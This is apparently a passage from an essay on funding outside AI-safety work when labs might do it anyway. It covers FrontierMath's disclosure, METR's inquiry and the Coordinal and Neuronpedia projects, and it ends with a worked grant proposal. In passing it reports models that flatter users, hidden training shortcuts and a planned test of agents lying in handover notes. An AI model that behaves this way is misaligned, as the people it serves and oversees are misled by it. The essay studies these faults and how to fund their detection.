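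Labs' clearest advantage is access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that evals require data, logs and access to models, and that frontier companies hold most of these. Some tests also need repeated adjustment to a particular model, which a company may not want to share before release. Google's finding about hidden shortcuts is an extreme case because it depended on a record of the training run.

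### How independent the outsiders are

An outside version is worth more than a lab's partly because the lab doesn't fund it, approve it or control what is tested and published. In practice, outside groups are often only partly independent in these ways.

FrontierMath is the best-known case. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, launched the benchmark in November 2024 with hundreds of original math problems, many of which would take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%, and Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in January 2025 that the group should have been more open. Its contract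 had prevented it from revealing the partnership sooner, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch kept back a set of problems to check OpenAI's results. When it tested the released version of o3 that April, the model scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so the score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But the arrangement gave people a reason for suspicion that a philanthropic grant would have avoided. It also shows that a lab can do the work by paying someone else, and a funder shouldn't assume that the result is as credible as an independent version just because another organisation's name is on it.

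METR's inquiry at OpenAI had stronger protections. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, the second time with fuller records after they had pointed out gaps. METR states that OpenAI made no redactions important to the report's conclusions beyond those the report notes. The report was valuable, but OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the activity on the wiki in May.

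A grant can replace a lab's money more easily than it can replace the lab's permission to test its models. As Apollo Research (2026) points out, the companies that let outsiders test models before release have done so voluntarily. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection and company policies often discouraged their work.

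Labs also help to fund outside research through the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which totals more than $10 million and includes philanthropic money. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first, but the forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The forum limited the first round of grants to research on deployed models, which would have excluded studies of models that a lab uses only internally. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a different kind of pooled fund that would choose and pay assessors so that they don't depend on the companies they assess.

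These limits affect the discount because an outside team's version has less of an advantage over the lab's own if the team needs the lab's approval to start and to publish. In that case, s is higher than the word "independent" suggests.

### Whether evaluation organisations do harm

Some critics think that funders should stop paying for outside evals. They argue that a worrying result achieves little unless a law stops the company from releasing the model, and that evaluators end up having to show that each model is dangerous when developers should have to show that it is safe. Evaluators also rely on labs for access and hire from the same small circle, so their presence can make the labs look better supervised than they are. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has said that its early work didn't provide meaningful oversight, because confidentiality agreements left it without formal permission to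 raise the alarm. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht warns that evals can make inaction seem normal and that the incentives favour less helpful evals.

Defenders reply that lawmakers can require a test more easily once someone has worked out how to run it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already provides for outside evaluation of the most capable models in many cases. They also point out that AI stays largely unregulated until someone persuades legislators to act, and that evals supply some of the evidence. Hiring from labs is hard to avoid in a field with so few experts. A related argument for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, is that most of the expertise is now inside the companies and the bill would create a market for verification outside them (Fortune, 2026).

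The reply about future laws is persuasive for tests a regulator could use, but it doesn't address the complaint about access. An evaluator that can't publish without a lab's consent does little for the public and may still make the lab look more credible. Gray Swan's tracker and METR's August report are much less open to this objection, since anyone can read their findings. The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that test results can stop a release, although the tests were OpenAI's own. If the critics are right about a project, its V is low or negative, so a low s is no reason to fund it.

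### Where s is low and where it is high

Evals and RLHF projects fall at both ends of the range. The ratings below are rough judgments for outside teams that can get the access they need and publish freely.

| Project | s | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running one test on several companies' models | Low | Labs seldom test their rivals |
| Investigating a lab's own accident | Low | The lab chooses which evidence to release |
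| Uplift study to inform regulation | Fairly low | The developer has a stake in the answer |
| Studying how RLHF rewards faults that users enjoy | Fairly low | Fixing them may make the product less popular |
| Benchmark that the lab will publish promptly with its code | High | Others can run it on any model |
| Finding flaws in one model so that its developer can fix them | High | The developer can use private results |
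| Test that depends on records from training | High | Outsiders rarely have the records |
| Making RLHF cheaper or better at following users' wishes | High | The lab wants the same result and can use it at once |

The same project can have a high or low s depending on its purpose. A test of whether models can write malware has a high s if its only use is to help OpenAI decide what to block, but a low s if an insurer wants to use it to find out which company's model poses the greatest risk.

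## How applicants answer the objection

An applicant who hears that labs will do the work anyway can dispute p, dispute s, or point to something else the grant would buy. They can also accept the objection and look for customers or investors instead. Public proposals and comment threads contain all these answers, and some are much easier for a funder to check than others.

### "The labs won't do this part"

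In 2025, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that researchers should already be handing some safety work to AI, such as building evals and attacking models to find weaknesses. Jacques Thibodeau replied in the comments that he and others were raising money for an organisation to do this. Another reader asked whether it would be more effective to pursue the ideas at a major lab.

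Thibodeau conceded that Anthropic was "already trying out some stuff" and that other labs would do something too. He thought this might be a reason to do "a bit less" outside the labs, but that there should still be some outside organisations. He cited existing evals and interpretability groups outside the labs as a precedent, though their existence doesn't show that funders were right to pay for them. His position fits the formula, which reduces a project's value without ruling it out.

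He also argued, more specifically, that an outside organisation could work directly with nonprofits and independent researchers, whereas labs would probably put less effort into automating other people's research. If so, p is low for that service even though it is high for the topic.

The other reader thought that progress would require access to frontier models and a lot of computing power, so people might do better to join a lab's safety team. Thibodeau replied that grantmakers, governments and cloud companies could supply the computing power. He thought the main bottleneck was the software that lets models carry out research, which could take more than two years to set up.

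Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta had made a similar case on Manifund for Coordinal Research, whose software was meant to take a research plan, run the experiments and write a report. They wanted to build it early so that safety researchers could benefit as soon as better models arrived. They listed four ways the project might fail: the models might not be good enough, computing might cost too much, researchers might not adopt the tools, or the tools might speed up capabilities research. They didn't list the risk that a lab would release something similar.

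Anthropic then released Claude Code, a coding agent that overtook an early version of Coordinal's software and later gained a feature Mehta had built separately. Mehta wound the project down in 2026 and concluded that labs and the makers of large agent frameworks build most safety tooling by default, faster than an outside group can. Coordinal had other problems, including two cofounder splits, too many products and too little money, but discounting its general-purpose software would still have been correct. Claude Code doesn't by itself provide the close work with outside researchers that Thibodeau had described, so a proposal limited to that work might have held up better against the objection. Applicants whose projects have several parts should estimate p for each part.

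Mehta also complained about grant decisions that took six months. Such delays make the objection stronger, because an applicant with a one-year lead over the labs loses half of it waiting for the money.

### "Their version would be worse"

Applicants can accept that labs will work on a problem and argue that the result will come late, stay private or cover only one company's models. In the Manifund application *Building a global AI governance safety layer*, the applicant says most labs "naturally focus on the safety of their own models" and proposes a system for governing AI across models and organisations. That description is fair, but it shows only that the labs' version would be narrower. A funder would still need evidence that anyone would adopt the broader one. The applicant has filed four patent applications and wants international protection, so investors may be a more natural source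 of money.

Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, asked on Manifund in 2023 for computing power for four projects he was supervising outside the company. One project looked for failures caused by RLHF. His collaborators had found models that flattered users or repeated their mistaken views, and wanted to know how much human feedback contributed to this behavior. Perez wanted to expose faults in RLHF so that researchers would develop something better, rather than to make RLHF more useful in products.

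The work on flattery was submitted to a conference by October 2023. OpenAI still released an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o 18 months later, so commercial work on RLHF hadn't solved the problem, though the outside research hadn't prevented the release either.

Before committing more money, Leopold Aschenbrenner, the regrantor who funded the projects, tried to find out whether OpenAI would cover some of the cost with free use of its models. Asking is a good way to test p, because a lab's answer to a request for support is better evidence than a guess about its incentives. But a refusal doesn't show that the lab won't do the work, since it may be planning its own version.

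### "The grant also buys something else"

Aschenbrenner thought the researchers on Perez's projects were probably quite junior, so "a lot of the impact might be upskilling". Eight of the 11 had come through Kidd's programme, MATS.

Hobbhahn made the general case for this in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after founding Apollo Research. He guessed that there were between two and 20 times as many capable people as places for them, depending on how much training they would need before contributing. He admitted that he had no solid method for this estimate and that, as a founder, he was biased. Critics worried that new organisations would keep people who could do more at a lab. Hobbhahn replied that people could leave, and that labs had the money and status to attract them.

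Training can make a large difference to a project's discounted value. Suppose a project is worth 100, with 60 from the research and 40 from training the people who do it. If p is 0.8 and s is 0.9 for the research, the project is still worth about 57, compared with 28 if all its value came from the research. An applicant who relies on this should say what the trainees would do without the grant. A funder can ask whether they have other offers and where the supervisor's previous trainees work now.

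A grant can also make an organisation less dependent on labs. When a Manifund user raised concerns about Epoch AI, the research group whose maths benchmark OpenAI had funded, Kidd suggested that donating through Manifund would "reduce their dependence on OpenAI". On this view, a lab's willingness to pay is a reason for philanthropists to give. But a donation reduces dependence only if it replaces the lab's money, so a funder can ask which contracts the organisation would turn down if it received the grant.

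### "Customers or investors should pay"

A similar objection to some proposals is that investors would fund them. In 2024 Utsav Singhal sought donations on Manifund for a tool that detects AI-generated media (*Empowering everyone to detect and combat AI-generated content threats*). Kidd called it "so obviously useful, I don't know why you need Manifund!" He offered to help with applying for venture capital, said he was surprised that eight investors he named weren't interested, and listed three organisations that he thought had a similar business model.

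Singhal replied that he had talked to banks, social media companies and dating sites. They liked the tool but wouldn't pay to prevent something that wasn't yet a threat to them, and investors considered it risky until it was sure to make money. A funder can check this by asking which companies he approached and what they said. But if those companies saw no threat, the funder should also ask whether they would use the tool if someone else paid for it.

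Funders sometimes refer applicants elsewhere for reasons other than the discount. In *ACX Grants Results 2024*, the writer Scott Alexander said he had passed some applications to investors or foundations that seemed a better match. He hadn't been able to fully evaluate some AI alignment projects, and he encouraged those applicants to try OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. He attributed most rejections to a lack of money.

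Hobbhahn went further in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), published as Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. He argues that some products can both make money and reduce the risks from much more powerful AI. His clearest example is monitoring. Many businesses will want to know when their AI agents are about to leak data or delete something important. Much of what a company learns by selling them this monitoring should also help it detect an agent that is working against its developers.

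A funder might expect someone to build such products anyway if they are profitable. Hobbhahn replies that customers may take years to appear unless somebody creates the market, and that a company interested only in profit would lack the necessary expertise and react to dangers too late. Stripe, which made it easy for developers to accept online payments, likewise didn't start until 2010, though people had been paying online since the 1990s.

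The main objection to safety startups is that the need for revenue will change what they do. Hobbhahn takes this seriously and gives the example of a company that sells safety evals to labs, then discovers that the same labs will pay more for capability tests and training environments. He also thinks theoretical research and most AI governance work are poorly suited to a business. Mehta's experience supports the worry. At a startup accelerator, he and the other founders interested in AI safety found that investors mostly wanted security software that sits between a model and its users.

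In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (2025), Thibodeau described the conflicting advice that founders receive. People ask anyone starting an evals company whether they are just "doing the homework for the labs". In the comments, one reader asked who would buy a safety startup's product, given that labs put little effort into the problem despite having more money and better tools. These criticisms have opposite implications for a grant, because p is high if labs would otherwise do the work themselves, but low if they would neither build the product nor buy it. In the second case, philanthropy may be the only way to pay for it.

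A funder who can't tell whether a project will find customers has options besides donating and rejecting the application. Hobbhahn suggests paying for a six-month trial, after which the money would become either a donation or a share in the company. When funding companies, Manifund already prefers investments and loans to grants, especially above $100,000, and it normally returns any proceeds to the regrantor's budget. If customers appear, the funder can get some money back and spend it on something more neglected.

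### Neuronpedia and the meaning of adoption

Neuronpedia shows how hard it is to interpret a lab's interest in outside work. According to Manifund, it started as a proposal for $2,500. It was first conceived as a game but became an open-source platform for interpretability research that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* lists LTFF and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants among its later funders.

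An applicant could cite Neuronpedia as proof that a small outside project can produce something labs need. A sceptic could reply that such wealthy companies would have paid for a tool they needed, and OpenAI did eventually pay for some of it. Both points are reasonable, but they apply at different times. Labs had little reason to fund Neuronpedia when it was an idea for a game, but once they were using the platform, a funder could reasonably have asked them to contribute before it gave more.

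Use of a tool by labs is good evidence that the tool is valuable, but weaker evidence that labs would build it themselves. Each lab may want a shared tool to exist but hope that someone else will pay for it. A lab that built its own might keep it private, which would leave academics and independent researchers without one. Applicants who mention adoption by labs should therefore say whether the labs have offered money, and who else would lose access if the project closed.

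### A proposal rewritten

In an invented example, a team asks for $90,000 to "build a benchmark for deception in AI models, because deceptive AI could be catastrophic and we urgently need better evals". A funder can easily imagine a lab doing this, so the team narrows the project to whether AI agents lie in the notes they leave when someone else takes over a long task.

| Part of the proposal | New text | How a funder could check it |
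|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Labs A, B and C test for deception in conversations. Lab A also tests agents that finish a task alone. | Read the reports published with each lab's newest model. |
| Gap | We found no public test of handover notes, and no lab runs its deception tests on rivals' agents. | Ask another evals group to name the closest existing work. |
| Evidence that labs will leave it | A researcher at Lab A told us that nothing similar is planned this year. Lab B declined to pay for it. Lab C didn't reply. | Contact the people named and ask what would change their plans. |
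| Access | We need only the versions that any customer can use. | Ask for a small pilot on one agent from each lab. |
| Publication | We will publish within 30 days of finishing. Labs may correct errors but can't block publication. | Read any agreements with the labs before paying. |
| Stopping point | If a lab releases a comparable test that anyone can run, we will stop building ours, spend up to $10,000 running theirs on other labs' agents, and return the rest. | Put the condition in the grant agreement and pay in instalments. |

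The evidence about the labs' plans is the weakest part of the objection. Lab A's researcher may not know what other teams intend, plans can change within months, and Lab C's silence means very little. These answers might reasonably lower p from 0.8 to 0.4, but not to zero. Comparing several companies' agents and publishing the results might lower s from 0.8 to 0.4, because a lab would be unlikely to do either.

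With those numbers, the original project keeps 36% of its value and the new one keeps 84%. But the new project answers a smaller question, so it may be worth less to begin with. If the original is worth 100 and the new one is worth 60, rewriting the proposal raises its counterfactual value from 36 to about 50. If the team picks a gap that labs ignore because it hardly matters, the new project may be worth less than about 43, and rewriting then lowers the proposal's counterfactual value.

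The first instalment should be large enough to produce a useful result, such as a published pilot on all three labs' agents, even if the team stops there. Mehta came to believe that grants too small for the work can do harm by keeping a project going without letting it succeed.
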